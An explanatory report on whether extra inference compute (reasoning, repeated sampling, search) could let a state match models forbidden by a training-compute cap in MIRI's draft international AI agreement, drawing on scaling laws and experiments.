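# National inference capacity as a substitute for forbidden frontier pretraining

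## What a training cap forbids and what serving clusters may still do

A training cap is a legal limit on the computation, or compute, that a developer may use to build one AI model. Researchers who want an international halt to ever larger models have made such a cap central to their most detailed proposal, because building the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. The same chips can also run existing models, and anyone with a copy of a model can use more compute on each question in the hope of a better answer. A state with large data centres for running models (serving clusters) might try to recover some of the performance that the cap denies it this way.

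### Training, inference and FLOP

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further, for instance by scoring the model's attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed.

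Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip usually used for comparison, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years at peak speed, or a thousand of them about 12 days. Because the quantities differ so widely, they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

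There are three main ways to spend more compute at inference:

- **Longer reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every extra token costs compute.
- **More samples.** The model produces many separate answers to the same question, and a majority vote, a test or another model picks one.
- **Search.** A program explores partial solutions, drops the weak ones and extends the promising ones, much as a chess program looks ahead through possible moves.

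The board game Go illustrates how much search can add in a favourable case. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating (a scale of playing strength) of 5,185 with search, and 3,055 when the same final model chose moves without search.

### The most detailed proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose staff expect superhuman AI, if built with present methods, to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a complete draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China, with a technical body that runs inspections.

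| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Illegal |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Legal only with prior approval and under monitoring |
| Training runs below 10^22 FLOP | Legal without approval |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Illegal above 10^23 FLOP |
| Running a model older than the agreement | Legal, whatever compute went into its training |
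| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Legal only at declared, monitored sites |
| Making new AI chips | Legal if inspectors can track them; annual limits possible |

The ban's threshold is low enough that two existing open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) exceed it: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the threshold on the grounds that nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system needs, and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for any given capability. The coalition could revise any of the agreement's thresholds later.

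Article IV restricts "monitored" training, which uses between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, more heavily than the word suggests. Before starting, a developer must hand over the training code and give inspectors access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. A separate version of Article IV, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but treats training as approved if the inspecting agency does not respond within thirty days.

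The draft treats models trained before the agreement differently from new ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable, and the draft leaves them in service but limits their further training. Any training of a pre-agreement model counts as post-training, even if the developer resumes pretraining where it stopped, and is limited to 10^23 FLOP.

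### What the draft does about inference and new chips

Article II defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Inference does not change the parameters, so none of the FLOP limits in Article IV applies to it, and a state could use 10^24 FLOP to answer a single question without breaching them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that running existing services such as ChatGPT is a legitimate use of the chips.

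Other articles qualify this freedom. Operators must accept continuous verification that their chips are not being used for training, and if inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be shut down. To make training easier to distinguish from inference, the technical body may restrict the bandwidth between chips, since present training methods need much more of it than inference does. It may also limit how fast chips calculate or move data. These measures could reduce serving capacity, because a model too large for one chip also needs fast links for inference, and a limit on calculating speed would lower the output of any cluster.

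The agreement's restrictions on research matter more for substitution. The operative text of Article VIII lists methods of training, chip design and chip fabrication among the restricted subjects but does not name inference methods. The commentary, however, includes advances in inference algorithms in the research that the ban would need to cover. On that reading, a state could use the reasoning, sampling and search techniques it had when the agreement began, at any scale its chips allowed, but could not lawfully develop much better ones. Negotiators would have to settle whether the ban covers inference research, because Scher and colleagues call a future innovation that makes much better use of inference a major risk to the agreement.

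They also concede that the scheme works only if no one has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm through inference. If someone has, controls on training are not enough, and controls on inference would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously that capable. The permission to run old models depends on that judgement, which would need to be reassessed at signing.

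Article VI allows chip production to continue wherever inspectors can track each chip from fabrication to installation. The two leading powers may cap annual output at a level that allows replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". Because Article VIII restricts research into more efficient chips, a serving fleet could grow somewhat while its chips barely improved. Existing large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

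### Where diplomacy stands

No agreement of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, and the version of their paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett) includes the same sentence.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though on subjects other than a training cap. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements from both sides quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times,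 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. When KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) appeared the next day, neither government had published the guardrails' content or a timetable for negotiating them. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training compute. Four days before Trump's announcement, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The two countries are therefore still contesting the hardware that a serving fleet depends on.

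MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a path to the treaty that starts with joint commitments against misuse and channels between senior officials. Verifiable limits on training come much later. The talks have reached the early steps at best.

### Two things a state might want to match

"Reaching the performance of the forbidden model" can mean two things, and the answer may differ between them.

One target is the best model that existed when the cap began. A state doesn't need a substitute for that model if its own companies built it and the state can use the weights. Other states have a fixed gap to close, because the cap stops the leader from moving further ahead through larger training runs.

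The other target is the bigger model that developers would have trained without a cap, which becomes harder to match every year. If everyone obeys the cap, nobody has this model. Matching it through inference would mean that the agreement had failed to hold capabilities down, at least for those able to pay for the inference.

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let A(T, c) be the share of some set of tasks that a model solves when its developer spent T FLOP on training and its user spends c FLOP on each task. A state holds a model with training compute T₀, and the target has T₁. Substitution succeeds on those tasks if there is some multiplier k for which

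A(T₀, k × c) ≥ A(T₁, c).

Perhaps no such k exists, however large. If one does, the state still has to pay for it on every task it cares about. The notation leaves out differences between real models in data and algorithms. The word "match" is also ambiguous. Users of the bigger model could raise their own c, so a state that equals the bigger model's quick answers may not equal its best ones.

How far a state is from the targets depends on the models it already has. A state without a frontier developer of its own would start from open-weight models. Scher and colleagues, using data from the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The next closest actor after those two countries would need perhaps a couple of years. The six-month figure compares companies in two countries,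 so it approximates the lag of open-weight models only to the extent that the best Chinese models are public. A state planning around a later cap would need a new measurement of the models then available.

We can use historical growth rates to roughly convert months into compute. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that pretraining compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three a year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 15 a year, or 1.2 OOM, so a six-month lag is about 0.6 OOM. Three years into a cap, the model that developers would otherwise have trained is about 3.5 OOM of effective compute beyond the frontier at the cap's start, and about 4 OOM beyond the open-weight model.

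These figures could be too high or too low. Ord thinks pretraining growth has slowed since 2024, while MIRI sees signs that algorithms are improving much faster than threefold. But after a few years of a cap, the second target is several times as far away as the first, even on a logarithmic scale.

### Ord's argument against relying on training compute

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has made the best-developed case that inference could undo limits based on training. His argument, published in February 2025 and revised in October, concerns what he calls inference at deployment, meaning extra compute for answering users' requests. He separately discusses using inference to produce training data for a new model.

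1. Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and both a rescinded US executive order and California's AI safety law use 10^26. Such a line makes sense if the models below it are generally weaker than those above.

2. Extra inference improves performance, and one can express the gain as an equivalent amount of pretraining. Ord takes ten times more inference to be worth three to ten times more pretraining, on the strength of earlier studies. In Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the February version, he offers a rule of thumb: effective OOM = OOM of pretraining + 0.7 × OOM of inference.

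3. A model below the line can therefore perform like one above it. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that receives 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs at the level of a 10^27 model. His rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the example rounds up slightly.

4. The user can choose where to spend. A tenfold larger pretrained model costs more on every request, whereas someone with a few important problems can apply a multiplier of 100,000 to those alone and leave everything else at the normal rate.

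5. Engineers can keep extending the range over which extra inference helps. Ord grants that many current techniques reach a plateau that no amount of compute will lift. He expects developers to push the plateaus back, and points to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, on a set of abstract puzzles.

6. Regulators cannot easily repair the threshold by counting inference too. Training compute is a fact about a model, settled once the model exists. Inference compute depends on what a particular user does with it on a particular day, so a combined threshold would have to govern uses as well as objects.

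In February Ord concluded that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of governing by training compute. In the milder October version, he wrote that it "complicates" the approach but that thresholds need not be abandoned, because models trained with a great deal of compute also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. He suggested adding a lower threshold for models whose post-training equips them for heavy inference, or testing capabilities directly with large inference budgets.

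Ord wrote about thresholds that trigger scrutiny, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid new training above its cap. His model of 10^24 FLOP is the largest that anyone could newly train under the draft, but a state could start from an older model well above that line. Like the companies Ord describes, the state could handle only one per cent as many tasks at once on the same chips if each task took a hundred times more inference.

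## What scaling laws predict about trading training for inference

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's performance from the resources that went into it. They rest on two approximations about cost. A language model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to read or write one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about three times as much per token. After each prediction the computer works back through the network to find how to adjust every parameter, and this backward pass takes twice the compute of the forward one. For a model that trains on D tokens:

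training compute ≈ 6ND

inference compute per token ≈ 2N

DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half the draft treaty's cap, and generating each token takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP.

Since N appears in both formulas, a bigger model takes more compute both to train and to run on each token. With 100 times the training compute, the split that gives the best predictions is about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so each token takes about ten times as much compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found roughly this pattern in published language models, with the compute per token close to the square root of the training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train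 and uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

As Ord argued, the user pays for extra sampling only on the questions that need it. Each sample is also cheaper with a smaller model. If the bigger model costs ten times as much per token, the owner of the smaller one can draw ten answers for the price of one from the bigger model.

### The loss law for training

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the results. It predicts the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

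L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

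The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the fit worse. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, a = 482, b = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, the best use of a training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio varies with training compute C as C^((α − β)/(α + β)), so it barely changes with the size of the budget when α and β are nearly equal, as they are here.

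We can use the corrected constants to estimate how a cap on training compute would affect loss. The best model at 10^24 FLOP has around 90 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.96. At 10^26 FLOP, the best model is ten times larger and has a predicted loss of 1.88. So a hundredfold increase in training compute removes a little over half of the loss above the floor.

The formula has no term for the compute a user spends on a question. It covers only the trade between parameters and data. A developer can train a smaller model on more text than the usual ratio calls for (overtraining), which takes more compute in training but less in inference. A state under a training cap wants the opposite, less compute in training and more in inference. Researchers have to look for that trade in performance on tasks, where a model can search or try again.

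### Epoch AI's estimate

Villalobos and Atkinson made the first systematic estimate of these trades, for Epoch AI. They fitted curves for four techniques, using data from game-playing programs, image models, and models that write code or solve mathematics problems. They also discussed a fifth technique, chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning), but found too little data to fit a curve. The table gives the furthest each trade could go.

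| Technique | Training compute traded | Inference compute traded | Does it save training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | No |
| Pruning (removing the least important parameters) | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM | No |
| Monte Carlo tree search (looking ahead through possible moves) | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Yes, where the program does not already search heavily |
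| Repeated sampling, few answers may be checked | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | Yes |
| Repeated sampling, checking is cheap | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Yes |
| Chain of thought | Not estimated | Not estimated | Yes |

The top two techniques reduce only inference compute. Pruning, for example, increases training compute because a developer must retrain the model after each round of cuts. A state that wants to use less training compute is therefore left with search, sampling and reasoning.

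From these fits and their own judgement, Villalobos and Atkinson drew three rules for models of GPT-4's generation:

- On most language tasks, 1 to 2 OOM more inference saves about 1 OOM of training. They exclude tasks that depend on specific facts or on narrow skills such as rhyming.
- On tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or that split into easier parts, 2 to 3 OOM more inference saves about 2 OOM.
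- Where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts do no harm, 5 to 6 OOM more inference saves 3 to 4 OOM. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics.

The exchange rate, meaning the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference needed to save one OOM of training, is therefore usually between 1 and 2. Under Ord's rule of thumb, one OOM of inference is equivalent to 0.7 OOM of pretraining, which implies a rate of about 1.4. A later model of economic growth by Epoch AI uses a rate around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In 2026, researchers estimated the rate again from released models.

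The limit on each trade matters more to a state than the rate. A six-month lag behind the frontier, about 0.6 OOM of effective compute by the growth rates given earlier, is within the first rule's limit. Three years of forgone progress, about 3.5 OOM, is within only the third rule's limit. Ord's example of a 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 one also needs the third rule, because it implies saving nearly 3 OOM of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that few economically important tasks would allow such easy checking, although they named hacking and chip design, both of which a government might care about, as possible exceptions.

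"More inference" can mean more than a bigger model uses or more than the same model ordinarily uses. In the programming example, which uses DeepMind's AlphaCode, the smaller model needs 1 order of magnitude less training compute than the bigger model but uses 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute per problem. That is 3 orders of magnitude more than the smaller model ordinarily uses. A state that has sized its clusters for ordinary use of its own model should plan for the increase of 3 orders of magnitude.

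The third rule has the weakest support. Villalobos and Atkinson extended their fitted curve over twice the range of the data and said they had low confidence in the result. They found that further samples eventually stopped helping Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, even when one correct answer among the samples counted as success. They suspected that gains in programming would also level off with enough samples.

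Combining techniques extends the range somewhat. In one board game, two techniques together saved almost as much as the sum of their separate savings. Villalobos and Atkinson regarded that as a special case, since techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. Except on tasks where answers are easy to check, they expected combinations to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude.

### Why each trade runs out

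If we plot training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude (OOM), the combinations that give the same performance form a curve shaped like an L with a rounded corner. Along the bottom arm, more training no longer reduces the inference needed, and along the upright arm, more inference no longer reduces the training needed. One kind of compute can replace the other only around the corner. Villalobos and Atkinson defined the useful stretch as the part where replacing one OOM of either kind takes less than 6 OOM of the other.

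The vertical part of the curve marks the limit on substitution, which is the smallest amount of training from which the technique can reach the chosen performance. If a state's best model was trained with less than that, no amount of extra inference with this technique will bring it to that performance.

The loss law gives an exact example of such a limit, though for the trade between model size and training data. A smaller model can match the 90-billion-parameter model's loss of 1.96 by training on more text, because a lower data penalty makes up for a higher size penalty. But the data penalty cannot fall below zero. With the corrected constants, a model with fewer than about 14 billion parameters has too large a size penalty to reach that loss, even with unlimited text.

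The gains from search diminish for a related reason. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the benefit follows an S-curve, in which extra search helps little at first, then steadily, then little again because most useful lines of play have already been explored. A search must also include at least one position, which fixes the bottom arm of the L.

How much repeated sampling can help depends on how the answer is chosen. If the user can submit only ten of a thousand programs, a filter has to choose them, and the gains stop early if the filter makes mistakes. If every program can be tested, more samples never hurt, but they help only on problems the model has some chance of solving.

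Training also affects how much a model gains from each extra sample. In the curve that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted to AlphaCode, the slope rises with the logarithm of training compute, on the assumption that bigger models explore more varied solutions. If that is right, a state with a smaller model starts from a lower score and improves more slowly with extra samples than the owner of a bigger model, who can also buy more samples.

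### The board game Hex

Researchers have measured the trade most cleanly in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many AlphaZero-style agents, which combine a neural network with tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses it to examine positions further ahead. Each position examined, or node, requires one run of the network, so the experimenter can set inference compute by choosing the number of nodes.

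Jones found that ten times more training compute could cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of a single-node search. An agent with a tenth of the training compute would therefore need about 15 times the search to play equally well, and one with a hundredth would need about 225 times.

A small amount of compute spent on search can replace a much larger amount spent on training. Jones's explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. The same applies to language models, since a user with one hard problem doesn't need a model that is better at everything.

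Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the experiment with more combinations of size and search and found that the rate changes with the level of play. They set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero, so weaker agents have negative ratings.

| Standard of play | Training saved | Extra search needed | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 OOM | A little over 1.6 OOM | About 1.6 |
| Strong | 1.6 OOM | 1.1 OOM | About 0.7 |
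| Perfect | None | None | No trade |

Among strong players, improving through more search takes less compute than improving through more training. Enlarging the network alone did not raise play above about −500 Elo, so any stronger agent had to search more nodes. As play approaches perfection, though, the range over which training and search can replace each other shrinks, and at perfect play a single combination minimizes both.

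Other work supports parts of this result. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible curve to Jones's data and correctly extrapolated the effect of adding nodes to an agent trained with 64. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but cites only Jones for the trade between training and inference.

Hex is well suited to search because the rules define every legal move, the program can simulate the consequences exactly, and each game ends with a clear winner. Someone using a language model to plan a military supply route has none of these advantages. The exchange rate of 1.2 therefore shows what is possible on a task with clear rules and fast feedback, and we should expect a worse rate on tasks without them.

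### A law with a term for samples

Until recently, the laws for training and the measurements of sampling were separate. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, joined them by adding one term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + g/k^γ

Here k is the number of samples drawn per question. The loss is now the average, over a set of tasks, of the negative logarithm of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the penalties for limited model size and data do not change. So in this formula too, sampling alone can improve a given model's results only up to a limit.

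The developer chooses N, D and k together, subject to two budgets:

6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget per token position

A model half the size can draw twice as many samples for the same inference budget. It matches the larger model only if the extra samples make up for the lower quality of each one.

Roberts and colleagues built a second version that predicts pass@k directly, which has to account for some questions being harder than others. If a model had a 10% chance on every question, ten samples would solve 65% of them. Real tests contain some questions that the model nearly always gets right and others that it nearly always gets wrong, and more samples improve the results little on either kind. The second version describes how the model's chance of success varies across questions with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends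 on the model's predicted loss.

They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using eight simple tasks such as completing a passage, recalling a fact or doing short arithmetic. They then set the inference budget at 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, the compute Chinchilla uses to generate one token, and extrapolated to training budgets of 10^25 FLOP. Both versions predict that the best model is far smaller than the Chinchilla rule implies and is trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The accuracy-based version predicts that even more overtraining is optimal.

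To test the forecast, Roberts and colleagues trained 21 overtrained models and predicted their results from 85 ordinary ones. The loss-based version was off by 2.8% on average and the accuracy-based version by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. At equal training and inference budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9%, while a Chinchilla-style model with 455 million reached 27.3%. The budgets imply that the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and sampled 27 times, while the larger was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and sampled twice.

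Some of these wins mean little in practice. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two models scored only 0.14% and 0.07%. After fine-tuning on that test's training questions, the best scores rose to 8.2% for the overtrained models and 3.4% for the others. Overtraining was still better after fine-tuning on three tasks, but the margin in the recommended ratio was smaller because overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

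All of these models are tiny by present standards. The largest training budget was 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 4.6 OOM below the draft treaty's cap and 5.2 OOM below DeepSeek-R1. The forecast for 10^25 FLOP extends the curve 5.6 OOM beyond the data, which cover only three OOM. This calls for caution because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the original Chinchilla law on runs outside the fitted data and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Roberts and colleagues list larger models and a more realistic account of inference costs as future work.

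The direction of the advice is more believable than the exact ratios. Companies already overtrain small models to save on serving costs. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 890. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, without counting the cost of use.

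### What a state under a cap should train

Under this law, a state with a fixed training budget and plentiful inference should train a smaller model on more data and sample it many times. A limit on total training FLOP still lets the state choose how to divide the budget between parameters and tokens.

If the state uses the full 10^24 FLOP that the draft allows with approval, the Chinchilla rule suggests training a model with around 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The state could instead train 9 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens and draw ten samples with the compute the larger model needs for one. With the corrected constants, the smaller model's loss is 2.01, compared with 1.96 for the larger one, so a single answer from it is about as good as one from a Chinchilla-style model trained with a sixth of the compute. Getting more but weaker answers is a good trade for code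 that a program can test, but probably a bad one for an intelligence assessment that nobody can check for years.

The advice is less useful for models the state already has. Their size is fixed, and the draft limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. That would allow almost 2 trillion more tokens for a model with 9 billion parameters, but less than 0.2 trillion for one with 90 billion. A state that begins the agreement with good small models could therefore extend their training much further, relative to their size, than a state that begins with large ones. A state might still prefer to begin with large models, since one trained earlier with compute well above the cap could outperform any model the state is allowed to train.

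A cap on training also raises the total compute needed for the same performance. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a developer who uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If a tenfold increase in training offsets a tenfold cut in inference (an exchange rate of 1), the developer can use 10 units on each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. A state already at its training limit can't make this trade and must keep using 101. How much this matters depends on the volume of tasks, because at low volumes inference never uses more compute than the bigger training run would.

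### Why the gains look cheap on a chart

Charts of inference scaling usually show scores rising in a straight line as compute increases. The compute axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used. If every tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points on a test, and a score of 20% takes 1 unit of compute, then 40% takes 10 units, 60% takes 100 and 80% takes 1,000. Going from 60% to 80% therefore takes a hundred times as much extra compute as going from 20% to 40%, though the two steps look identical on the chart.

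Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) points out that exponential growth in compute is typical of brute force. When researchers simply ran models repeatedly on problems with checkable answers, scores between about 20% and 80% also rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. A straight line is therefore not evidence of an efficient method. A steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score, would be better evidence.

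Training also has diminishing returns. Under the loss law, scaling it up a hundredfold lowered the loss by only 0.08. But a developer does the larger training run only once, while a state that relies on inference must use the extra compute again for each new task.

This cost normally falls over time. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold a year, and Ord added that compute itself gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Ord concluded that a thousandfold cost would fall to a normal level in around five years. A state could not count on that under the draft treaty, because the restrictions on research could slow both improvements.

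## Controlled experiments with long reasoning, repeated sampling and search

Scaling laws predict how much training compute extra inference could replace. Researchers can test these predictions by taking models that differ mainly in training compute, giving the weaker one more compute per question, and seeing whether it catches up. Jones did this for the board game Hex. Most experiments with language models date from 2024 or later and use school mathematics and short programming problems, because answers to these problems are easy to check.

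### How the three methods work

In a long reasoning chain, a model keeps extending a single attempt, and each new token depends on everything it has already written. The model can therefore find a mistake and try another route before it gives a final answer, but it needs training to do this well. In earlier work, merely asking a model to correct itself had mostly failed, so Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S* on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. The fine-tuned model improved as the chain of revisions got longer, but it also changed about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the experimenters still needed a rule for picking one answer from the chain. Later models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, learn in post-training to write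 long chains by default.

Best-of-N is repeated sampling with N answers, which differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. The simplest way to pick one is a majority vote, which needs no checker but works only if identical answers can be matched and counted, as numbers can, and the correct answer is the most common. A learned verifier is a second model that scores each answer. The user picks the answer with the highest score, or adds up the scores of identical answers and picks the one with the highest total. An exact test, such as a proof checker, accepts or rejects each answer independently of the others.

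Tree search applies the verifier before the answer is finished. In beam search, the model writes N candidate first steps. A verifier trained to judge single steps then scores them. The program keeps the best few and has the model continue each in several ways, repeating until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search has the model write k further steps before each score, which multiplies the computation by k + 1. To train the step verifier, Snell and colleagues had the model finish solutions from many intermediate steps, which gave an estimate of how often each step led to a correct answer.

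### How coverage grows with more samples

Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one correct answer (pass@k, also called coverage) is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per sample | 100 samples | 10,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
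|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

If each sample has a small chance p of solving a problem, a model needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of solving it at least once, so each tenfold drop in p requires ten times as much inference. An experimenter can't easily distinguish a very small p from zero. A model that fails 10,000 times in a row could still have a p of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

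On a test with many questions, coverage is the average over the questions. To estimate it, researchers draw a large number of answers N to each question, count the correct ones C, and work out how often a random set of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − binom(N − C, k) / binom(N, k)

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in up to 10,000 samples per problem. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real faults in published software, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used two stronger models together,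 fixed 43%.

Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit it with coverage ≈ exp(a × n^b), where n is the number of samples and a and b are negative. Models from the same family had curves of the same shape, shifted sideways. If that holds generally, a weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's samples to match it at any level of coverage, and that multiple is the k in the substitution condition given at the start. This is better news for a state than the AlphaCode fit by Villalobos and Atkinson, in which the slope rose with training compute.

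The one clear exception was the Pythia family, whose eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. The same family did well on mathematics, where repeated sampling raised the 160-million-parameter model's score from 0.27% to 57% on problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions for secondary schools. A planner therefore cannot tell from a near-zero score with one sample whether repeated sampling will work, and a state might need different training data more than a larger training run.

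Independent samples also waste compute by repeating each other's work. In *Share More, Search Less*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 64 parallel attempts at competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tracked the intermediate findings in each. As the attempts went on, a growing share of the findings in one duplicated those in another. Pooling the findings and feeding them back to every attempt raised accuracy for the same waiting time. Under the broader reading of the MIRI draft's research ban, a state could use this method but not improve on it.

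### Finding the correct answer

Coverage counts a question as solved if any sample is correct, but the user needs to know which one. Brown and colleagues tried selecting among answers to MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model, using majority voting, a learned verifier, and the two combined. Increasing the number of samples a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy.

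Majority voting levels off because it never selects a correct answer that appears only rarely. The learned verifier might have done better, since the correct answers usually came with sound reasoning that a verifier could in principle recognise. The team read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to easier word problems and found that over 90% were valid.

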